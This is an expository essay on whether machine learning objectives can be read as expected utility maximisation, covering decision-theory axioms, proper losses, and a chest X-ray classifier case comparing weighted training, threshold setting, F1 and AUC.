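# Whether machine learning objectives can be read as expected utility maximisation, and what that reading assumes

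## Expected utility and the objectives of machine learning

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of choice under uncertainty. Someone who follows it assigns a number, the *utility*, to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products and chooses the option with the largest sum. Machine learning engineers adjust an image classifier until its average error over many pictures is small, or a game-playing program until its average score is high. The quantity they minimise or maximise is the system's *objective*. It is usually an average of some number over uncertain cases, so it resembles an expected utility, but whether it is one, and whose, depends on what that number represents.

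Expected utility grew out of an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game, as Holland and Tanabe (2021) recount in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average payment is 2·½ + 4·¼ + 8·⅛ + …, an endless sum of ones and therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the money instead. That average is the logarithm of 4, so a player with this utility and no other wealth would value the game at exactly 4 ducats.

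Bernoulli chose his utility function directly. Two centuries later, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived the function from a person's preferences between gambles.

### The four axioms

A *lottery*, in this theory, is any probability distribution over outcomes. Driving to work is a lottery, with perhaps a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of arriving late. Choosing at random between two lotteries combines them into a third. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which one lottery has chances of 70%, 30% and 0% for three prizes, and another has chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. Someone who plays the first with probability 0.6 and the second otherwise has overall chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as textbooks now call them, are four conditions on one person's ranking of all such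 lotteries.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. A commuter meets this condition for one pair if she can rank a train that is late one day in ten against a car that is late one day in five, or can call them equally good. But the axiom covers every pair, including those nobody will ever face. The philosopher Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, finds it plausible where all the options are pension plans, but much less so where the outcomes include curing cancer and eradicating poverty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about the axiom, and remarked that without it utility becomes a list of numbers instead of a single number.

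*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose someone violates this by preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. If she starts with milk, she will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for milk, which leaves her with the drink she started with and three pennies poorer.

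*Independence* is the condition that if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided both gambles have the same alternative, whatever it is. Someone who prefers a weekend in Rome to one in Paris should also prefer a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of Rome to one with a 10% chance of Paris, if losing has the same result with either ticket.

*Continuity* is the condition that if B ranks strictly between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people object that no chance of winning £10 could make up for any risk of death. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

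Lists of the axioms vary. Stefánsson adds a fifth, which says that only the overall probabilities count. For example, a prize is worth the same whether it depends on getting three heads in a row or on drawing the one yellow ball among eight. Li's definition of a mixture already contains this condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list has no axiom called independence, but their conditions on combining utilities have the same effect.

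The theorem runs as follows. Given a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that she finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when

Σ pA(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ pB(o) · u(o),

where pA(o) and pB(o) are the probabilities of outcome o under the two lotteries. Li reports a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

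People often violate the conditions, most famously independence. The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic example in 1953. In Stefánsson's version, people first choose between £2,400 for certain and a draw that pays £2,500 on 33 of 34 tickets and nothing on the other. Many take the certain money. They then choose between £2,400 on 34 tickets out of 100 and £2,500 on 33 tickets out of 100, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Choosing the certain money means that u(2,400) > 33/34 · u(2,500) + 1/34 · u(0). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66 · u(0) gives 0.34 · u(2,400) + 0.66 · u(0) > 0.33 · u(2,500) + 0.67 · u(0), which contradicts the second choice. Economists mostly treat this as a fact about how people behave and keep expected utility as the standard for how they should behave. Some philosophers, including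 Stefánsson, defend the Allais choices as reasonable.

### What the numbers mean, and where risk aversion fits

Suppose a person likes apples best, then bananas, then citrus fruit. To find her utilities, set u(apple) = 1 and u(citrus) = 0, then find her *indifference point*, the probability of an apple at which a gamble between an apple and citrus is exactly as good to her as a banana for certain. If that probability is 75%, then u(banana) = 0.75.

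The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, because utility has no fixed zero or unit. If u represents her preferences, so does a + b·u for any a and any positive b, and no other function does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with temperature, where for a long time nothing in nature fixed the zero or the size of a degree. Squaring the fruit utilities gives 1, 0.5625 and 0, which keeps the order of the fruits but changes how some gambles rank. A 60% chance of an apple is worth 0.6 on either scale, so it ranks below a banana at 0.75 but above one at 0.5625. So two objectives can agree on which outcomes are better but disagree about which gambles to take.

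The utility scale is also specific to one person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that their construction gives no basis for comparing different people's utilities, so anyone who adds them together needs some other basis for weighting them.

Expected utility theory can represent caution even though it averages over outcomes, because utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose a person has £10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. If she bets £5,000 on a coin flip, she ends up with either £15,000 or £5,000, and the average of the two square roots is about 96.6. Declining the bet gives her a utility of √10,000 = 100, so she refuses it even though it is fair in money. She would pay up to about £670 to avoid it. Economists call her utility curve concave, meaning that each further pound adds less utility than the one before. The theory represents ordinary risk aversion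 as a concave curve and a taste for risk as a convex one.

Critics object that expected utility theory puts all of a person's attitude to risk into the shape of her utility curve. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even bet to win $105 or lose $100, however rich she was, must also turn down an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum at all. It would be absurd to describe anybody this way. Others object that two people might value every pound alike and still differ over a bet because one of them enjoys gambling, a difference the theory cannot represent separately. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised this and accepted it, writing that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate."

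### From utility to loss

Statisticians arrived at a similar formula by starting from losses instead of utilities. Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions, which he published as a book in 1950, starts with a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions and a *loss function*, which gives a number for how bad each action is in each state. Below, *loss* always means how bad a prediction or action was once the truth is known. For example, carrying an umbrella might have a loss of 1 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a loss of 5 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 30%, the expected loss is 1 with the umbrella and 1.5 without it, so carrying it is the better choice. Reversing the signs turns this into a comparison of expected utilities, −1 against −1.5.

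The sign change is harmless, but minus a loss is a utility only if the loss has the right scale for gambles, meaning that an even chance of losing 10 or nothing must be exactly as bad as losing 5 for certain. The definition of a loss function does not guarantee this. In Wald's set-up, according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the function that values actions and the list of possible states are both subjective to the decision maker.

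Wald called expected loss *risk*, and machine learning has kept the term, though economists use it for situations in which the probabilities are known. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces Wald's usage to his choice to minimise loss where an economist would maximise welfare. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes Wald's risk as the mean loss of a decision rule over the samples it might receive in a given state. A rule thus has one risk for each state, and the statistician must also put probabilities on the states to average these risks into a single figure. Someone who declines to do so may use a criterion other than expected utility maximisation. One such criterion is to minimise the risk in the worst state. Another, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the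 shortfall from the best action in each state.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, but Savage later derived them from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and showed that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, they yield both a utility function and the person's own probabilities for the states.

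With these pieces the comparison with machine learning is short. A *predictor* is a rule that turns an input, say an email, into a prediction, say a probability that the email is spam. The expected utility of an act a and the expected loss of a predictor h are

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)  and  R(h) = Σ P(x, y) · loss(h(x), y),

where s is a state of the world, x an input and y the truth about it.

| | Expected utility of an act | Expected loss of a predictor | What training computes |
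|---|---|---|---|
| Option | act a | predictor h | predictor h |
| Unknown | state s | next email x and its true label y | which stored email comes up |
| Weights | the person's probabilities P(s) | true frequencies P(x, y) | 1/n for each of n stored emails |
| Number | utility u(a, s) | loss(h(x), y) | loss(h(x), y) |
| Choice | highest sum | lowest sum | lowest sum, so far as the search finds it |

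The last column is there because nobody knows the true frequencies. Engineers replace them with a set of past examples, give each example equal weight and minimise the average loss over the set. As Holland and Tanabe set out, this step assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the future cases. The probabilities in the formula are then the frequencies in the dataset. If 40% of the stored emails are spam, the objective gives spam a probability of 40%, even for a user whose own mail is 5% spam. Copying an example doubles its probability. Engineers sometimes double the loss on certain examples because mistakes on them matter more, and this has the same effect on the sum. The objective alone therefore doesn't show whether a heavy weight reflects a belief or a value.

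Taking the average is also a choice. Holland and Tanabe call it a tacit assumption and survey alternatives, including quantiles of the loss, penalties on its variance, and the average loss of the worst-served group. Suppose one email filter makes errors on 2% of emails for the 90% of users in the majority and 20% for the minority, while another makes errors on 5% for everyone. The average error rates are 3.8% and 5%, so minimising expected loss selects the first filter, even though it is much less accurate for the minority. Minimising the worst group's error selects the second, but that criterion is not an expectation of a number attached to outcomes.

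### Losses that make honesty the best report

When a system outputs a probability, the loss compares it with whether the event happened. A *strictly proper loss* has its lowest expected value only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign, so that the score is a reward the forecaster maximises, and note that Bayesian statisticians often call such scores utilities. More recent literature mostly minimises the score, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) suggests that "loss functions" might be the better name under that convention.

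The most widely used example is the *log loss*: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let the true chance of rain be q and let the forecaster report p. Her expected loss is

E(p) = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p).

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p < q, zero at p = q, and positive when p > q, so p = q is the only minimum. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.693 for a hedged report of 0.5, and 0.765 and 1.389 for overconfident reports of 0.9 and 0.99.

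Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose an employer pays the forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, she expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.7 from reporting 1, so she exaggerates. A rule that scores only whether the outcome she rated likelier occurred is *proper* but not strictly so, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On loss functions which minimize to conditional expected values and posterior probabilities*, characterised the losses whose expected value a model minimises by predicting the true conditional averages. Squared error and cross-entropy, which is the log loss averaged over cases, are among the simplest.

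The true probabilities minimise every strictly proper loss in expectation, but two such losses can rank other forecasts differently. If the true chance of a flood is 5%, a forecast of 0.1% has a lower expected squared error than a forecast of 15% (0.050 against 0.058). Its expected log loss is higher (0.346 against 0.249), because log loss heavily penalises giving a very low probability to a flood that then happens. Since no real model predicts the true probabilities everywhere, the choice between the two losses is partly a judgement about which errors are worse.

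### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, systems that act repeatedly and whose actions affect what they face later. At each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, often *discounted* so that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 5 make a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 · 5 = 5.05. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each situation. Each policy produces a lottery over whole runs, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return, so the return plays the role of utility in the theorem. Adding a constant to the utility of every run would not change which policies are preferred, but adding a positive constant to every reward can, because it favours longer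 runs.

Much of the field takes it as standard that its objectives match expected utility. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines a rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of its performance measure. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. This hypothesis requires a further axiom about sums over time.

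### Three readings of an objective

Someone who calls an objective an expected utility may be making any of three claims. On the *formal reading*, the objective is the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome. On the *preference reading*, that number represents the preferences of some person or group over outcomes and risks. On the *behavioural reading*, the trained system chooses as an expected utility maximiser would.

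Any function from outcomes to numbers can formally be read as a utility function, even one that counts the vowels in an email. Ranking lotteries over emails by their average vowel count satisfies all four axioms, because numbers are always comparable and averages of averages are again averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a person's existing preferences and showed that a number could represent them. An engineer starts by writing down the number, and the resulting ranking may not match anyone's preferences.

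A spam filter trained on log loss is trained to minimise an expected loss, but that loss does not represent what the recipient wants. The loss is 4.6 if the filter gives 99% to "spam" and the message is a job offer, and it is also 4.6 if the filter gives 99% to "genuine" and the message is an advertisement. Hardly any recipient thinks those two mistakes equally bad. The engineers may still have had a sound reason to choose log loss, since it favours accurate probabilities, and they can account for how bad each mistake is later.

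The preference reading can be tested, at least in principle. If an objective scores three outcomes 0, −1 and −10, anyone whose preferences it represents must be indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of the worst outcome, with the best otherwise. We can ask people whether they are. Some economists would resist the question, because on what Stefánsson calls the formalistic interpretation, a utility function merely summarises choices and need not correspond to anything in the chooser's mind. He replies that anyone who *recommends* an option because it maximises expected utility needs utilities that exist before the recommendation. Designers use objectives in this way, to settle what a system ought to do, so they cannot justify the numbers by appealing to the system's later choices.

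The behavioural reading is a claim about the trained system rather than its training objective. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes representation theorems as showing that an agent whose preferences meet certain constraints can be represented as having numerical beliefs and desires. This requires an agent with preferences between options, and a system can have low expected loss without being one. Suppose engineers compare a handful of simple spam filters and choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which gives 95% to "spam" whenever a message contains the word "prize" and 10% otherwise. The filter itself compares no options, and it would return the same two figures if every cost and frequency in the engineers' comparison had been different. Large trained systems are far more complicated, and some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable agent must come to satisfy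 the axioms. Such an argument would have to rest on how the system chooses, because the filter was selected using an objective of the same form.

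## A chest X-ray classifier that must weigh missed disease against false alarms

A chest X-ray classifier estimates the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and the hospital then decides whether to treat. Leaving a patient with pneumonia untreated is a *miss*, and treating a patient without pneumonia is a *false alarm*. Few uses of machine learning fit expected utility theory this closely, because the hospital has a real decision to make and doctors can say how bad each mistake would be.

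### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio that Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, use in their main example. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss 99 and a correct decision 0, and let p be the probability of pneumonia. Leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of 99p, and treating her has an expected cost of 1 − p. Treatment is the better choice when

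1 − p < 99p, that is, when p > 1/(1 + 99) = 1%.

A patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia has an expected loss of 2.97 without treatment and 0.97 with it, so the hospital should treat her even though she is almost certainly healthy. For a patient with a 0.5% chance, the figures are 0.495 and 0.995, so the hospital should not treat her. In general, if a false alarm has loss F and a miss has loss M, the hospital should treat patients whose probability of pneumonia is above F/(F + M). Charles Elkan gave a closed formula of this kind in a 2001 paper, and much of the later work on errors with unequal losses builds on it.

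A correct decision can be given a cost of zero, although a patient with pneumonia is badly off even when treated. She has pneumonia whatever the hospital does, so her illness adds the same amount to the cost of both options and doesn't affect which is better. The cost of a miss is how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it.

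The threshold is an indifference point, so it can also be used to test the preference reading. A doctor who is undecided about a patient at 5% must think a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. The figure of 99 came from how rare the disease was in the data, not from asking doctors this question. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) reports that CheXNet, a well-known pneumonia classifier from 2017, used a class weight of about 0.99 because only 1.27% of the images in its data showed pneumonia. Such a weight may match how bad a doctor thinks a miss is, but nothing guarantees it.

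Even if someone did ask, it isn't obvious whom to ask. Autor and colleagues write that the engineer's preferences could reflect those of the doctors who use the advice, the hospital that buys the system or the software company that builds it. The list leaves out patients, and a company that fears lawsuits over missed pneumonia could easily want a higher ratio than a patient worried about unnecessary antibiotics.

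The calculation assumes that every miss is equally bad, whether the patient is a healthy twenty-year-old or a frail man of eighty-five. It also assumes that treating one patient doesn't use up a bed that another needs. It requires the classifier to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 3% of the patients to whom it gives a 3% probability really have pneumonia. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital with one fixed threshold needs much less than full calibration. If the threshold is 1%, giving 60% to patients whose true probability is 80% does no harm.

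A larger problem is that medical datasets often contain a far higher share of sick patients than the clinics where the classifier is used. Suppose half the training X-rays show pneumonia, but only 1% of a clinic's patients have it. The odds of pneumonia are 99 times lower at the clinic, so an output of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) corresponds to a probability of about 0.25% there (odds of 1 to 396), well below the threshold. The clinic therefore has to correct the classifier's output before comparing it with the threshold.

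### Training on the costs, or applying them afterwards

Once the engineers have settled on the penalties for missed disease and false alarms, they can either build them into the training loss or train on the ordinary log loss and apply the penalties to the finished classifier's predictions.

In the first method, which Autor and colleagues call weighted training, the engineers multiply the log loss by 99 for every picture that shows pneumonia. For a patient whose true probability is q, the expected loss of predicting p is then

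−99 · q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p),

and setting the slope to zero puts the minimum at

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

For the 3% patient this is 2.97/(2.97 + 0.97), or about 75%. The two numbers in the fraction are the expected costs of not treating and of treating, so the weighted prediction exceeds 50% exactly when treatment is the better choice. A true probability of 1% becomes 50%. With several possible diagnoses, the best weighted prediction for diagnosis y is

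w(y) · q(y) / Σ w(k) · q(k),

where w(k) is the weight on diagnosis k and q(k) its true probability. Unlike the log loss, the weighted loss is not strictly proper, since a classifier minimises it by reporting 75% for a patient whose probability is 3%.

In the second method, which Autor and colleagues call ex post weighting, the engineers train the classifier without weights to estimate q itself, then apply the same formula to its output. If the network could learn the true probabilities, both methods would lead to the same treatment decisions. Real networks learn imperfectly, and many engineers expect weighted training to do better because it puts more emphasis on reducing the mistakes that matter most. Autor and colleagues call this expectation the "aligned learning premise" and argue that it can be false.

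Their explanation separates two things that a loss affects. One is *choosing* which number to output, given what the network can detect in a picture. The other is *learning* which features to detect. The weighted loss gets the choosing right, as the formula shows. Learning happens through many small changes to the network, each in a direction that lowers the loss, so a feature that hardly lowers the loss has little influence on the result.

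Weighting the loss can weaken learning. Suppose that, given the features a network has learned so far, a group of patients each have a 30% chance of pneumonia, and that another feature of the X-ray would split them into halves with chances of 10% and 50%. Detecting this feature lowers the best achievable expected loss by 0.102 under the log loss, but by only 0.008 under the weighted loss, with the two weights scaled to average 1. The predictions that minimise the weighted loss for chances of 10%, 30% and 50% are 92%, 98% and 99%, so telling these patients apart does little to reduce it.

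At very low probabilities the effect reverses, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. If the group starts at 0.5% and the feature splits it into halves at 0.1% and 0.9%, detecting it is worth 0.0026 under the weighted loss and 0.0018 under the log loss. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of their training pictures, so a network that starts by predicting that rate for everyone is in the range where weighting strengthens learning. Experiments are needed to test whether weighting does the harm that is possible in theory.

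### What happened with X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues used a public collection of chest X-rays and kept the 91,324 images with a single label, either one disease or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer network on 70% of these images and tested it on 20%. In four versions of the task, they gave one disease 99 times the weight of every other label. The four diseases were pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (an abnormal substance in the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In a fifth version, they weighted each label by the inverse of its frequency. They also used two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave 99 times the weight to cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100, because these were the hardest classes for the network.

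They trained the network five times with each method under each of the seven weightings. They compared the methods on the weighted loss and on what they call classification utility. To calculate this utility, they score each test picture by the weight of its class if the network names the class correctly, and zero if it doesn't, then average the scores. The averages over the five runs were as follows.

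| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
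| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had a lower average weighted loss than weighted training in all seven cases, even though weighted training was the method that trained networks to minimise that loss. In six cases, the worst run of ex post weighting had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The exception was infiltration, the most common of the four diseases. For pneumonia, however, unweighted predictions without any correction did worse than weighted training.

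The differences in utility are smaller. To three decimal places, there is no difference for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and the difference for cats is 0.001. Utility depends only on which class the network names, so a better probability often doesn't change the decision. The pneumonia figure also depends on very few patients, because at 0.3% of the pictures, the test set would contain only about 55 cases. For each run, the table uses the training stage that did best on the test pictures. A hospital couldn't select a network this way, although the procedure was the same for both methods. Autor and colleagues published the study in November 2025 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review.

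The utility function in these experiments is also cruder than a doctor's. It assigns the same penalty to mistaking an enlarged heart for a collapsed lung as to mistaking it for a healthy chest. In an appendix, Autor and colleagues propose a loss with a separate penalty for each pair of true and predicted diagnoses, so that confusing two diseases with similar treatments can carry a smaller penalty.

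In the earlier study, Caplin and colleagues trained networks to detect only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, and found a much smaller effect. They gave pneumonia a weight of 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 (and the other class the remainder), then compared how useful the predictions were after the best possible conversion. Under the loss with the 0.99 weight, predictions from training at 0.7 scored 0.01365 and those from training at 0.99 scored 0.01370, a difference of less than half a percent. Autor and colleagues found a larger effect in their own results, and take this as a sign that the problem grows with the number of classes.

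Caplin and colleagues also tested something close to the behavioural reading. Given the information they contained, the networks' outputs were close to what an expected-loss minimiser would report, and they followed the weighted formula at each setting. But the networks did not learn like an agent that picks the best option from a fixed set of things it could learn. Such an agent would never do better on its own loss by using what it had learned under another, and they rejected this hypothesis (p = 0.0014). The results did fit a model in which the network acts as if learning had a cost, but this is a weaker claim, because the costs are whatever numbers make the behaviour look optimal.

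A utility function can describe the hospital's preferences exactly and still be a poor training loss. It determines which decision is best given the probabilities, but a training loss also has to lead the model to good probabilities, and a different function may do that better. An engineer who trains on plain log loss doesn't necessarily think misses and false alarms are equally bad, because her view of the two mistakes may appear only in the threshold.

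### When weighting in training helps

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to put the costs into training or apply them to the decision. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that the choice would make little difference. In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) argue for putting the costs into training when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities.

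Their argument considers a model that uses two measurements per patient and can only separate the sick from the healthy with a straight line. Training on log loss fixes the line's slope, and changing the threshold afterwards shifts the line without turning it. In their example, the best boundary is also a straight line, but its slope depends on the costs. A model trained without the costs has the wrong slope, and no threshold can correct it. Training on a loss built from the costs can produce the right slope, although Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that the usual weighted log loss sometimes fails to.

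They then trained simple models on samples of 500 cases, repeating each experiment 100 times. On a set of German loan applications, with one mistake five times as costly as the other, the average cost was 0.796 with plain log loss, 0.685 after adjusting the threshold and 0.627 with weighted log loss. On two tasks with three classes, adjusting the predictions afterwards made the results slightly worse. Weighted log loss did about as well as plain log loss on one of these tasks (0.782 against 0.785) and worse on the other (0.746 against 0.726). The gap between the methods narrowed with a larger network, which fits the X-ray results, where the network was far larger than any of these models.

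Results in other recent comparisons also depend on the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the retraining of a network's last layer and judges a model by its error rate on the class it classifies less accurately. Weighting helps when the classes are only mildly separated and hurts when they are far apart. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that no method that used the costs beat standard training consistently on real datasets, and that the one clear success came on synthetic data. Those methods included Elkan's threshold, so the results give no general support to applying the costs after training either. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced costs more than any cost-based training method did on a frozen network.

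Each approach also has a practical advantage. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) argues that weighting often makes 0.5 a suitable threshold, so nobody has to estimate one. In its study of drugs that may injure the liver, the weighted and unweighted models were equally accurate, and the unweighted one was slightly better calibrated. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) argues for adjusting the threshold after training, because no one then has to retrain the model when the costs change. A hospital that thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm can use the same classifier as other hospitals and set its own threshold at 1/21, or 4.8%.

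### Why F1 puts no fixed value on a patient

Engineers often compare trained classifiers by a summary score instead of an expected loss. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and two classifiers, each at its own threshold, give the following results.

| Classifier | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost at 99 to 1 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 2 | 300 | 498 | 69.8% | 0.16 |
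| B | 24 | 6 | 40 | 634 | 95.4% | 0.51 |

A *hit* is a sick patient whom the classifier flags. At the hospital's costs, A is better because its four extra hits are worth more than its 260 extra false alarms. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it ranks B far ahead. Accuracy is still an expected utility, but with a cost ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50% instead of the hospital's values.

F1 also ranks B ahead, and its relation to utility is stranger. It is a popular score where the class of interest is rare, and its formula is

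F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses).

F1 does not count healthy patients whom the classifier correctly clears. With 50 hits, 50 false alarms and 50 misses, F1 is 100/200 = 0.5. Turning one miss into a hit raises it to 102/201, a gain of about 0.0075. With 90 hits, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, F1 is 0.9, and the same change raises it to 182/201, a gain of about 0.0055. Removing one false alarm raises F1 by about 0.0025 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second. So finding one more sick patient raises F1 about three times as much as removing one false alarm when the classifier is poor, and about 1.2 times as much when it is good.

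Flagging one more patient, whose probability of pneumonia is p, raises the numerator of F1 by 2p on average. It always raises the denominator by 1, because a sick patient adds 2 through the hit and removes 1 from the misses, while a healthy one adds a false alarm. Over a large group of patients, flagging her therefore raises F1 when 2p is greater than the current F1, or p > F1/2. This threshold is 25% when F1 is 0.5 and 45% when it is 0.9. Maximising F1 would therefore mean treating a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia under the worse classifier but not under the better one, although her illness and the treatment are the same. F1 would have to be 0.02 for the threshold to match the hospital's 1%.

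F1 isn't an expected utility if we value patients one at a time, but it can be if we treat the whole table of hits and mistakes as a single outcome. We can then average F1 like any other utility. However, this makes the value of diagnosing one patient depend on how many others the classifier got right, and it is hard to think of a doctor or patient with such preferences.

### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

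Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. As a hospital lowers its threshold from 100% to 0%, it catches more of its sick patients but also treats more of its healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients treated. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

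The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so dividing every prediction by ten leaves it unchanged. The patient who scored 3% would then score 0.3% and go untreated at the 1% threshold. The AUC therefore overstates how useful a badly calibrated classifier will be to a hospital that uses its probabilities without recalibrating them.

The statistician David Hand made a deeper objection in 2009, which Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss 1 − c, so that the best threshold is c, and let R(c) be the classifier's expected cost per patient at that threshold. If the classifier is calibrated and a fraction π of patients are sick, then

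AUC = 1 − (average of R(s) over all patients) / (2π(1 − π)),

where s is the score that the classifier gives each patient. A classifier that gives everyone the score π has an expected cost of π(1 − π), so its AUC is 0.5, as it should be.

The AUC is thus an average of expected costs, but the classifier's own scores determine which cost ratios go into the average. If most of its scores lie near 50%, the AUC mainly measures how well it would serve a hospital that considers the two mistakes about equally bad. If most lie near 1%, the AUC mainly measures how well it would serve a hospital that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing two classifiers by AUC can therefore judge them by different views of how bad a miss is. Hand considered this incoherent, since the importance of a missed illness shouldn't depend on which software the hospital is testing. He proposed a measure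 that uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier.

Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that the hospital always sets the best threshold for its costs. They assumed instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen patient, whatever the costs, and that all cost ratios are equally likely. The AUC is then a linear function of expected loss, and the distribution of cost ratios is the same for every classifier.

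The reply preserves the formal reading only by assuming that the hospital ignores the relative harms of missed disease and false alarms when it decides whom to treat. That assumption is odd for pneumonia, where treating one patient doesn't stop the hospital from treating another. It makes more sense where capacity sets the threshold. If a hospital doesn't know how many intensive care beds it will have and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, the number of beds determines the cut-off, and the ranking is what matters. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC for roughly this situation, and probability-based measures when a hospital decides patient by patient.

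### Scoring classifiers by their consequences

Most researchers do not choose their scores this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common score at two of them, appearing in more than half the papers. The AUC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health. Squared error and log loss were rare as final scores, even though log loss is standard for training.

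Squared error and log loss are both averages of expected costs, taken over a spread of cost ratios that is the same for every classifier. Suppose many hospitals have thresholds c spread evenly between 0 and 1, each with a cost of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. A sick patient with a prediction of p goes untreated at every hospital whose threshold is above p, at a cost of 1 − c each time. Adding up these costs from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2, half the squared error. Dividing each cost by c(1 − c) before adding gives −ln p, the log loss. The division gives much more weight to hospitals with extreme thresholds, which is why log loss is so large when a sick patient has a prediction of 0.1%.

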